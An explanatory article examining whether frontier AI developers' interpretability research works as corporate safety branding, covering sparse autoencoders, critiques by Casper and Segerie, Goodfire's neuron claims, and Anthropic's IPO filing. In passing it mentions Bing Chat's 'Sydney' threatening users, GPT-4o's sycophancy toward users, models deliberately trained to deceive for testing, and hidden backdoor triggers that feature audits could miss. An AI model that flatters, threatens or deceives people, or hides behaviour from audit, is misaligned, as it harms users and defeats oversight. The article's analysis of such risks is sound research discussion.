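# Interpretability publications as corporate safety branding for frontier AI developers

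## What are interpretability publications, and what would make them branding?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) publish a lot of it and present much of it as safety work. Critics say that publishing it also improves the companies' standing with customers, investors, recruits and regulators. Defenders answer that the research is real and that developers have published findings that embarrass them. Both sides could be right, because people use words like "branding" and "safety-washing" for several different accusations. To tell these accusations apart, readers need to know something about what the research consists of and how it reaches the public.

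### How the methods work

A language model is a large arithmetic procedure for continuing text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to each list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again. The rules that the layers apply come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it continues text well, and Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the resulting strategies are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

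Anyone with access to the model can read its activations, the numbers in its middle layers, but a single activation rarely means anything. The usual hypothesis is that a model holds more concepts than it has activations. It gives each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, and lets the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, compares activations to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing outside a word. A feature is a direction that researchers have matched to a concept a human can name.

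The easiest way to look for a concept in a model is with a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model detects anger in a customer's message. She feeds it a few hundred angry messages and a few hundred calm ones, records the activations, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. For a new message, she measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A probe can find only the concept she chose to look for, and how well it does so depends on how well her examples cover that concept. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

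With a sparse autoencoder, researchers need not choose the concept beforehand. This is a second network, trained to break a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The autoencoder takes the activations $x$ from the middle of the model and computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature, replacing negative values with zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each feature, plus a constant $b$:

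$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The squared error penalises bad reconstructions. The sum after $\lambda$ penalises the use of many features at high strength, so training favours descriptions with few active parts. Neither term measures meaning, which is assigned after training, when a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name for it.

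The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. One of the remaining features is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone.

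Steering means raising or lowering a feature or direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. This helps because a feature might accompany a topic without affecting what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. That is decent evidence that the feature is related to the bridge inside the model, and that the connection isn't just the labeller's interpretation.

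Circuit tracing links features into chains. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a short blog post on two Anthropic papers from March 2025, describes it as an extension of the previous year's features into "attribution graphs". Each graph shows which features influenced which others between one prompt and its answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", they found an internal step that represented "Texas", and they could manipulate it. The graphs are incomplete, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says they "(partially) reveal" the steps.

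### How the research reaches the public

Developers publish interpretability research in at least six forms, of which only the peer-reviewed paper has to pass outside review. A journal or conference sends the manuscript to researchers elsewhere, who can demand changes or reject it. A preprint is a manuscript on a public server, whose staff screen submissions lightly and do not referee them. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research as long illustrated articles on a website it runs itself, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Blog posts and videos retell the results for a wider public. System cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, now include some interpretability too. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, includes a probe for whether the model recognised that it was in a test. Outsiders may comment on any of these,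 but the developer alone decides what goes into all of them except the peer-reviewed paper.

The lack of peer review is a smaller problem than outsiders' inability to rerun the experiments. Referees seldom rerun experiments themselves, and plenty of good machine-learning research circulates for months before anyone reviews it. But outsiders can't repeat this work because Claude is proprietary, "for both safety and competitive reasons", as Templeton and colleagues put it. They also left out the model's size and the units on certain plots. To check whether features matched their labels, they had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade examples on a scale from 0 to 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for use on open-weights models, which anyone can download. This lets outsiders test the method, but not what Anthropic has reported about Claude.

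The 2024 study shows how one result appears in these forms. Templeton and colleagues published it on Anthropic's own site on 21 May 2024, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. They called the work "very preliminary" and their set of features incomplete, and wrote in the abstract that they had no rigorous way to judge whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also warned readers not to make too much of the features they found related to deception and power-seeking, because a model can represent lying without actually lying.

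Anthropic's blog post on the study called it the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". VentureBeat reported that researchers had "for the first time" glimpsed the workings of the AI mind. Within days, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of this 24-hour demonstration, is listed under "Product" on the company's website. It refers to "millions of concepts" found in the model, whereas the paper reports millions of features, most of which no person had examined individually.

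The information sheet for business customers goes furthest. Under "Regulatory Readiness", Anthropic tells companies in fields such as financial services that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model arrived at a given output. Anthropic adds that the research is at an early stage and that much remains to be done before the techniques are practical, so the sheet can't be called false. But an audit trail is useful only if it records what actually happened inside the model, and Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to check that.

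### Safety-washing and greenwashing

Critics suspect developers of using interpretability publications for safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety progress when it does little for safety. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen et al., 2024) traces to a 1986 essay by the environmental activist Jay Westerveld. He had noticed a hotel chain urging guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, a practice that also cut the hotels' laundry bills.

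Scholars have not settled whether greenwashing requires an intention to deceive. Spaniol and colleagues compared 79 definitions and derived six requirements, including that nobody can substantiate the claim and that the company intends to deceive. The towel notice is a doubtful case under that test, since reusing towels presumably does save water. In *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing*, Nemes, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) define greenwashing as any communication that gives a falsely positive impression of an organisation's environmental performance, "intentionally or not". An older definition, which Spaniol and colleagues quote from Lyon and Maxwell, is selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes the good news about itself but not all of the bad. This is probably the most useful of the three for research publications, because a company can fit it without publishing a false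 sentence.

The best-known definition of safety-washing in the research literature, from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is narrower: misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. The researchers gave dozens of models a general capabilities score and found that results on around half of the popular safety benchmarks they tested closely followed it. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with the capabilities score, so a developer could raise its "truthfulness" score by training a more capable model. The study did not assess interpretability, because it left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks.

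Their account of where safety-washing comes from is easier to carry over. They name three processes:

- Safety by association: people take a paper for safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it.
- Public relations: a company reports safety metrics that rise with capability in order to look responsible, above all when the public or regulators are pressing it.
- Optimising grant applications: researchers describe capabilities work in the language of safety because funders pay for safety.

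Association is the process most likely to affect interpretability at a frontier developer, because the team's name and its place in the company mark its output as safety work before anyone reads it. Grant-seeking matters less for people on a company's payroll. Only the public-relations process involves a company's deliberate effort to shape its image, and Ren and colleagues write that confusion over what counts as safety can be exploited "intentionally or not". *Safety Washing* (2026), which proposes an audit rubric for language models, applies the term to evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a model is, regardless of motive.

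Papers from an Anthropic fellowship programme set off a heated argument on AI safety researchers' internet forums about whether safety-washing has to be intentional. Some participants said that it does by definition, so "accidental safety-washing" makes no sense, and that the term is a personal attack on people who sincerely want to reduce the risks of AI. If such people do unhelpful work, they argued, the simpler explanation is that they are mistaken. Their opponents replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either. They compared safety researchers at AI companies to tobacco company scientists, who may think themselves honest while their errors keep favouring their employer. On this view, work is safety-washing if the company's incentives explain its direction better than a neutral concern about risk would. The defenders objected that many senior AI safety researchers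 had joined the industry because they were already alarmed about AI, whereas tobacco scientists had not usually joined theirs out of alarm about cigarettes. This is a fair defence of the researchers' character, but it does not answer the charge that they are biased without knowing it.

Safety-washing is also harder to establish than greenwashing. An auditor can estimate a factory's emissions and compare them with its advertisements. AI has no agreed measure of safety to compare with a developer's claims, and Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has spread to milder harms and new kinds of harm. A broader meaning makes it easier to call a piece of research safety work in good faith, and easier for someone with a stricter definition to call the same research a sham.

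### Three different claims

A person who calls interpretability publications branding may mean that the company, or the people doing the research, do not believe it helps safety and publish it to look responsible. Internal messages, testimony from former staff, or proof that managers had buried a result they knew to matter would support this claim about beliefs and motives. An expensive programme that ran for years without publicity would count against it. The lack of public complaints from former employees is only weak evidence against it, since some may have signed agreements that forbid criticism.

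A milder accusation is that the researchers mean what they write, but the company chooses and presents their work with its reputation in mind. Testing this means checking whether the company ran studies it never published, whether it promoted flattering results in videos but left awkward ones in appendices, and whether its wording grew bolder between the paper and the page for customers. For the 2024 study, the wording did grow moderately bolder. Unpublished studies are much harder to check for, because outsiders have no list of what Anthropic's researchers tried.

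One could also claim only that the publications improve a developer's reputation, whatever anyone intends. Testing this would require finding out whether customers, recruits, investors or officials think better of a developer because of its interpretability research, or ask less of it in other respects. Press coverage such as VentureBeat's is a small piece of evidence, though a friendly article does not show that any reader changed a decision.

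People arguing about branding often answer one of these claims with evidence about another. Proof that a researcher has worried about AI risk for fifteen years is a good reply to the charge of insincerity, but it has no bearing on which of her results the company chose to promote. Similarly, proof that a paper brought its publisher admiring headlines is not evidence about the researcher's motives.

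The quality of the research also doesn't determine whether a publication is branding, because a paper can be both good science and good publicity. Golden Gate Claude was some of each. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label predicts, and a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge was a vivid demonstration. It was also fun, and people remembered it. Ten months later, Willison introduced the circuit-tracing papers as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude".

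## Who says developers use interpretability for safety-washing, and what is the reply?

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, was probably the first to make the accusation in detail against a particular paper. On 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder study of Claude 3 Sonnet, he wrote that the study was full of brilliant experiments, but that he was starting to wonder whether the team was doing practical safety work or "safety washing to score points in social media, news, and government".

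### Ten predictions and a score

On 5 May, Casper had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would do, with a probability for each. He chose the tests himself, but he could not invent one after seeing what the paper lacked. By his count, the paper did three of the ten things. He gave it credit for a proof of concept on a useful kind of task, because the researchers had found features related to safety. He gave it no credit for finding and removing a harmful behaviour the model had learned from its training data, because he required a method for doing this that could compete with the alternatives.

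To score the paper, he awarded it $1-p$ points for doing something he had predicted with probability $p$, and took away $p$ points if it did not. A paper therefore gains little by doing what he expected and more by surprising him. With three successes among ten predictions, the total comes to

$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

Casper's ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74 expected successes. The paper fell short of that by less than one success, and a fourth would have brought the score to +0.26. The predictions that came true were exactly the ones he had thought more likely than not, so the result was a mild disappointment at most. The score also measures the paper only against Casper's expectations, so it can't show whether Anthropic was safety-washing. Casper relied on separate complaints for that claim.

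### What Casper objected to

Casper thought the researchers had cherry-picked their examples. He called the experiments "streetlight demos", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. For example, Anthropic's team found a Golden Gate Bridge feature and then showed what happened when they turned it up. In the comments under his post, Casper described a harder test, in which researchers would fix a list of changes to the model's behaviour beforehand and then see whether the autoencoder's features could produce them.

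Casper also wanted a comparison with rival methods. Engineers can already change a model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, or by steering it along directions they found without an autoencoder. He saw no evidence that sparse autoencoders did this better, though he admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train before anyone can use it. According to *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on the study, the researchers ended with a short comparison. They pointed out that a developer has to train the autoencoder only once per model, that later searches take little computing power, and that it can turn up things nobody thought to look for. These are reasons to expect the method to be useful, but Casper was asking whether it had outperformed other methods on a practical task.

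Casper also objected to the paper's wording. He called headline claims like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" a motte and bailey, meaning a bold claim whose author can retreat to a modest one when somebody objects. The claim about sparse autoencoders is true if it means that the method finds some features people can interpret, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that large models are now interpretable. He complained that the paper left out earlier research on "interpretability illusions", in which the label for part of a network fits one collection of text and fails on another. He wrote that peer reviewers would normally catch such problems and that Anthropic did not take part in peer review.

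His last complaint was about promotion. He said that whenever Anthropic released interpretability research, the company and its employees published the same posts, announcing groundbreaking progress and a model even more interpretable than they had thought, with more work still to do. He believed Anthropic had also arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear alongside the paper, though he granted that the article included useful criticism. An article on the day of release suggests that somebody briefed the reporter in advance. Universities routinely brief reporters this way, so the briefing is evidence of a publicity effort but very weak evidence of insincerity.

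### The replies

One reader answered that Anthropic's researchers had been candid about how much they had left to do. The same reader pointed to a passage where they doubted whether their methods were "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about", and quoted Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's senior interpretability researchers, who had told the *Times* that many challenges remained. (In the same sentence he had said that the thing that seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock", which is hardly a cautious remark.)

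Some of the caveats reached the public. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) repeated the company's line about a "first ever detailed look", but it also quoted the researchers admitting they had no estimate of how many features there were. It added that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had. This is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic hid the limits of the work, but it doesn't help with the missing comparison, which disclosure alone can't supply.

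Other readers defended the choice of experiment because nobody had known whether a method that worked on tiny models would also work on a commercial one. One reader noted that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. This is the best of the replies, because it gives a scientific reason for Anthropic to run the experiment it chose. However, outsiders also couldn't compare sparse autoencoders with rival methods on Claude, so that was Anthropic's job too.

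Casper had also blamed Anthropic's presentation for other people's claims, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's statement to policymakers that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. A reader replied that the firm was responsible for its own false statement. Casper accepted much of this and agreed that Olah explained well how much remained to be done. But he said that when officials come to believe that researchers have solved interpretability, we have to ask where they got the idea, and he suspected that headline claims had contributed. He thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their sentences would be harder for people with an agenda to misuse. He admitted that this was an annoying request and might not be worth the effort.

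More cautious wording seems to do little harm, at least in headlines. "Sparse autoencoders find some interpretable features in a large model" is only slightly duller than the original. But accusing researchers of careless headlines is a much weaker charge than the one Casper began with, because a researcher who writes one may care a great deal about safety.

A few readers defended the publicity itself. One said eye-catching results build excitement for interpretability research, and another said hype is useful because it attracts sharp criticism. Both may be right, but neither denied that the publications work as promotion.

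### Has the research made models safer?

Casper's suspicion would matter less if the research had clearly made models safer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it hadn't and probably wouldn't soon. He wrote that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He thought that catching a deceptive model by looking inside it wasn't feasible, and that even a complete understanding of neural networks would leave many dangers in place. He also thought researchers judged the field's achievements by a lenient standard of their own and overhyped them. He particularly criticized the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, because he couldn't see how their interpretability work reduced risk more than other work they could have done.

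The best use Segerie could find for interpretability research was outreach. He noticed that even a rough introduction to it held his students' attention better than a carefully prepared session on risks, so he began scheduling it early in his course. He was a little ashamed of using interpretability's appeal this way, which resembles what critics suspect the companies of doing.

One reader objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, and that the only way to tell whether a line of research is promising is to examine the particular arguments for it. A Google DeepMind researcher defended the company's interpretability work as a bet on creating new tools that others could use to build alignment techniques. Another reader agreed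 that detecting deception with interpretability would be very hard, but thought the alternatives were harder still.

After Anthropic's 2024 study, Segerie went back over his essay and graded his own claims. The success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him, and he said he had been too confident. He also thought he had probably been wrong to fear that interpretability would do harm by helping developers build more capable models. He stood by much of the rest:

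- He still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. (Later in the same review he did mention a company, Sieve, that claimed to have steered a model more precisely with sparse autoencoders than with the alternatives.)
- He thought a reconstruction that captured 65% of the variance would amount to a very poor copy of the model.
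- He doubted that a list of features could show that a model was safe. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it meets a secret trigger. If the autoencoder's training text never includes the trigger, the autoencoder may never find a feature for the bad behaviour.

He thought there was a 70% to 90% chance that his complaints about hype and safety-washing still held, and he saw no significant change.

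*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, August 2025) defends the field against people who dismiss it. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, wrote it for a meeting that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. He also rejected the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus devised a way to trace which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find the best image classifier of its time.

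Potts conceded nearly everything on safety, however. He was optimistic about the long run, but said that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer and that he had no success story to point to. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the day when such tests stopped working. He advised his colleagues to "diversify away from AI safety".

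Potts's successes are mostly improvements in how well models perform, and some count as interpretability only under his broad definition, which includes any close analysis of how networks learn and behave. They are good evidence that the research is worth doing, but they don't settle whether developers are right to classify it as safety research.

In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* described 2024 and 2025 as disappointing years for sparse autoencoders. Different teams had mapped the same model and reported different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, they generally failed to outperform simpler methods. In hindsight,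 Casper's demand for comparisons looks well judged. But it is normal in science for a method to disappoint after a fair trial, and the results are not a fair reason to question the motives of people who tried it early.

Casper kept working in the field. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with many others, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Goodfire, and that paper did go through peer review. His involvement suggests that he thinks the research can be worthwhile, though he may still suspect Anthropic of safety-washing.

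Some critics would be unmoved even if interpretability worked. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She was talking about the company's safety image in general, in response to an announcement that she took as a sign that it was "open for business". She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harm, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Someone with that view would think a reliable detector of scheming models addressed the wrong problem.

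### Goodfire's good news

People can get more excited about interpretability research than the result justifies, even when no frontier developer publishes it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata announced what he called good news about neural networks. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, which studies other organisations' models and does not train frontier models itself.

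Cammarata's essay is about neurons, the individual units whose outputs are activations. Most researchers had given up on reading neurons one at a time, because a single neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the classic example, a neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, or overlapping concepts. Cammarata had helped to propose it, but he now thinks he and others misread the evidence. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shapes. Other neurons start by detecting one pattern and then detect related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

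In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had managed to interpret in GPT-2 XL. The newsletter thezvi objected that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. That would still be a large improvement, although he had much better AI tools the second time and may have applied a looser standard.

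Some OpenAI staff praised the work extravagantly. Dean Ball wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history", and Roon, who posts under that name, thought people might remember it as a major moment in the history of science. Interpretability researchers were calmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also worried about completeness, because a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone yet form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. One observer, quoted by thezvi, complained that half his feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field hailing the second coming,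 and the other half was interpretability researchers saying "it's... fine".

Cammarata had called the essay "a working hypothesis" and the audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) noted that he kept his observations separate from his speculations. But his essay's title contains no hedge, and people repeat titles more readily than qualifications. Ball's caution also varied with format. His post was ecstatic, but in his longer essay for Hyperdimensional he warned that Cammarata "may well not be right".

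So some of the hype around interpretability comes from readers. Many badly want to hear that AI is understandable, and those furthest from the research are the least able to judge how much a result shows. This supports the people who told Casper not to blame Anthropic for every exaggeration. It also supports Casper's point about defensive writing, because in both cases the caveats were in the text and a bold claim was at the top.

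Goodfire is not a disinterested publisher, though. Investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, and it has as much reason as any developer to want people excited about interpretability. The people praising it may not have been disinterested either. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Nothing public suggests that Ball or Roon was speaking for OpenAI, or that the talks influenced them. The episode shows only that this kind of excitement can arise without a frontier developer's publicity department behind it.

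The celebrations also came before most of the technical evidence. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, almost four weeks after the essay. Part of the idea had already appeared in January, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders can.

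Later research has given Cammarata some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. Judged only by its inputs, one neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, because it responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

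Shone and Dunlap did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic published it on its site. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they ran the kind of comparison Casper had requested two and a half years earlier. Steering open models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples.

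## What does a developer gain from a reputation for safety research?

The charge of safety-washing assumes that a developer benefits from looking safe. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify what that benefit might be for each kind of safety research. They first counted what three developers had published.

### Eighty papers

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" reviews 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. It defines the term as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. A paper counted as a company's if the company had posted it on its own website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The papers were found by going through the companies' websites by hand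 and using a program to search arXiv titles for safety-related terms. Each paper was put in whichever of eleven categories fitted it best, even if it belonged in several.

| Kind of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
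| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models unlearn dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

Researchers train the deliberately misaligned models in the ninth row to deceive or otherwise misbehave, to test whether a safety technique works on them. A suspicious reader could see the 19 to 1 ratio as a sign of branding, because interpretability produces attractive pictures of a model's concepts, while research on misaligned models produces examples of models behaving badly.

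The count is weak support for that suspicion, because it measures papers and not staff or money. Delaney and colleagues noted that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. A developer that explains how it defends its models against attack, on the other hand, may be helping the attackers. So interpretability's share of the papers is probably larger than its share of the work. Most of the interpretability papers also came from one company. Delaney and colleagues credited Anthropic with 12 out of 17. (Their results list 19 such papers. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of a fault in their code.)

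The count is also out of date. It stops two months after Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, which it expected to take a long time. Over the past year it had turned to research that might help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Some of this research would be hard to categorize if someone repeated the count today.

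### What a selfish company would study

Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company could gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, its dealings with regulators, and whether the research makes its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between kinds of safety research. Their analysis therefore describes what a company would do if it cared only about its own interests, and it can't show whether any real company is sincere.

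Interpretability will probably do little for a company's reputation with customers, at least in the near future, because most customers would not notice the progress. Technical recruits would notice it, which would help with hiring. Other kinds of safety research seem like better advertising. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult people, and robustness research might have prevented Microsoft's Bing Chat from threatening users around its launch under an alter ego called "Sydney."

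Regulation could give a developer reason to want either faster or slower progress in interpretability. Several governments were considering rules that would require companies to explain certain automated decisions, and a developer with a lead in interpretability would find those rules easier to meet than its competitors would. But progress in interpretability could encourage governments to pass such rules, and a developer that expected them to be burdensome might prefer the science to move slowly.

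A company that understands its models better should find them easier to improve. Delaney and colleagues thought this benefit could be large but was indirect, since nobody knew which improvements would follow. They also suggested that Anthropic's history and values might explain the number of interpretability papers better than incentives that all developers share.

If Delaney and colleagues were right about customers, critics have a problem, because a paper that customers don't notice is a poor advertisement. However, Delaney and colleagues reached this view by reasoning, without asking any customers. Anthropic's marketing staff seem to think that at least some buyers care. Besides the sheet that promises an "audit trail", Anthropic has an information sheet for businesses on safety and security, which describes its research into models' "inner workings" as helping to keep AI "a reliable and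 beneficial tool for enterprises".

### What Anthropic told investors

A company going public must publish a prospectus and can be sued if it misleads buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its unusual legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The company also says the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", which refers to developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

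Interpretability is part of how Anthropic introduces itself, even when the subject is shares. Its web page announcing the filing includes the company's standard description, in which it says it is working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" (Anthropic, 2026).

The prospectus also lists risks related to Anthropic's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that these include the reputation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic also warned investors that its reputation for safety could hurt it. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, describes a warning that Anthropic's public positions on AI safety and regulation could damage its image and lead the authorities to treat it worse. The possible consequences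 include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, disadvantages in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees.

These warnings don't show how much Anthropic thinks its reputation is worth. The risk section runs to 93 pages, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Listing a risk takes little effort and may help the company in court later.

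What Anthropic chose to emphasise in its S-1 is probably more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document in the newsletter thezvi, concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If its managers had expected investors to pay extra for a developer that makes such sacrifices, they would presumably have emphasised them. However, Toyo Keizai's *アンソロピックがIPO申請､目論見書で浮き彫りとなった｢倫理的で安全なAI開発｣のジレンマ* reports that the founders told investors they would sometimes make decisions that did not put profit first.

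The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set nine days earlier, raising $81.3 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That day Amodei promised to keep investing in safety research, including interpretability, and to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing new models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

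A promise to go slowly when safety requires it did not stop people from buying shares, but this does not show that they were paying for safety. They were buying part of a company whose revenue for the first half of the year had risen from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. They also could not change its safety policy if they disliked it, because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote.

### What customers pay for

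Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". That's plausible, but reliability is also just a feature of a good product. A law firm may pick the model least likely to invent a court case without knowing anything about the developer's interpretability research.

Amodei made a more specific case in an essay on his website. He wrote that some businesses can't use AI models at all because nobody can explain the models' decisions, and gave the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. A lender would have an obvious reason to pay for interpretability, since it could then use a product that it currently can't. But it would be paying for a method that works, because a reputation for interpretability research would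 not satisfy the law. The reputation alone would earn money only if a customer signed a contract because it expected such a method or believed one already existed. Anthropic's promise of an audit trail could have that effect on a hurried buyer, but whether it has is unknown.

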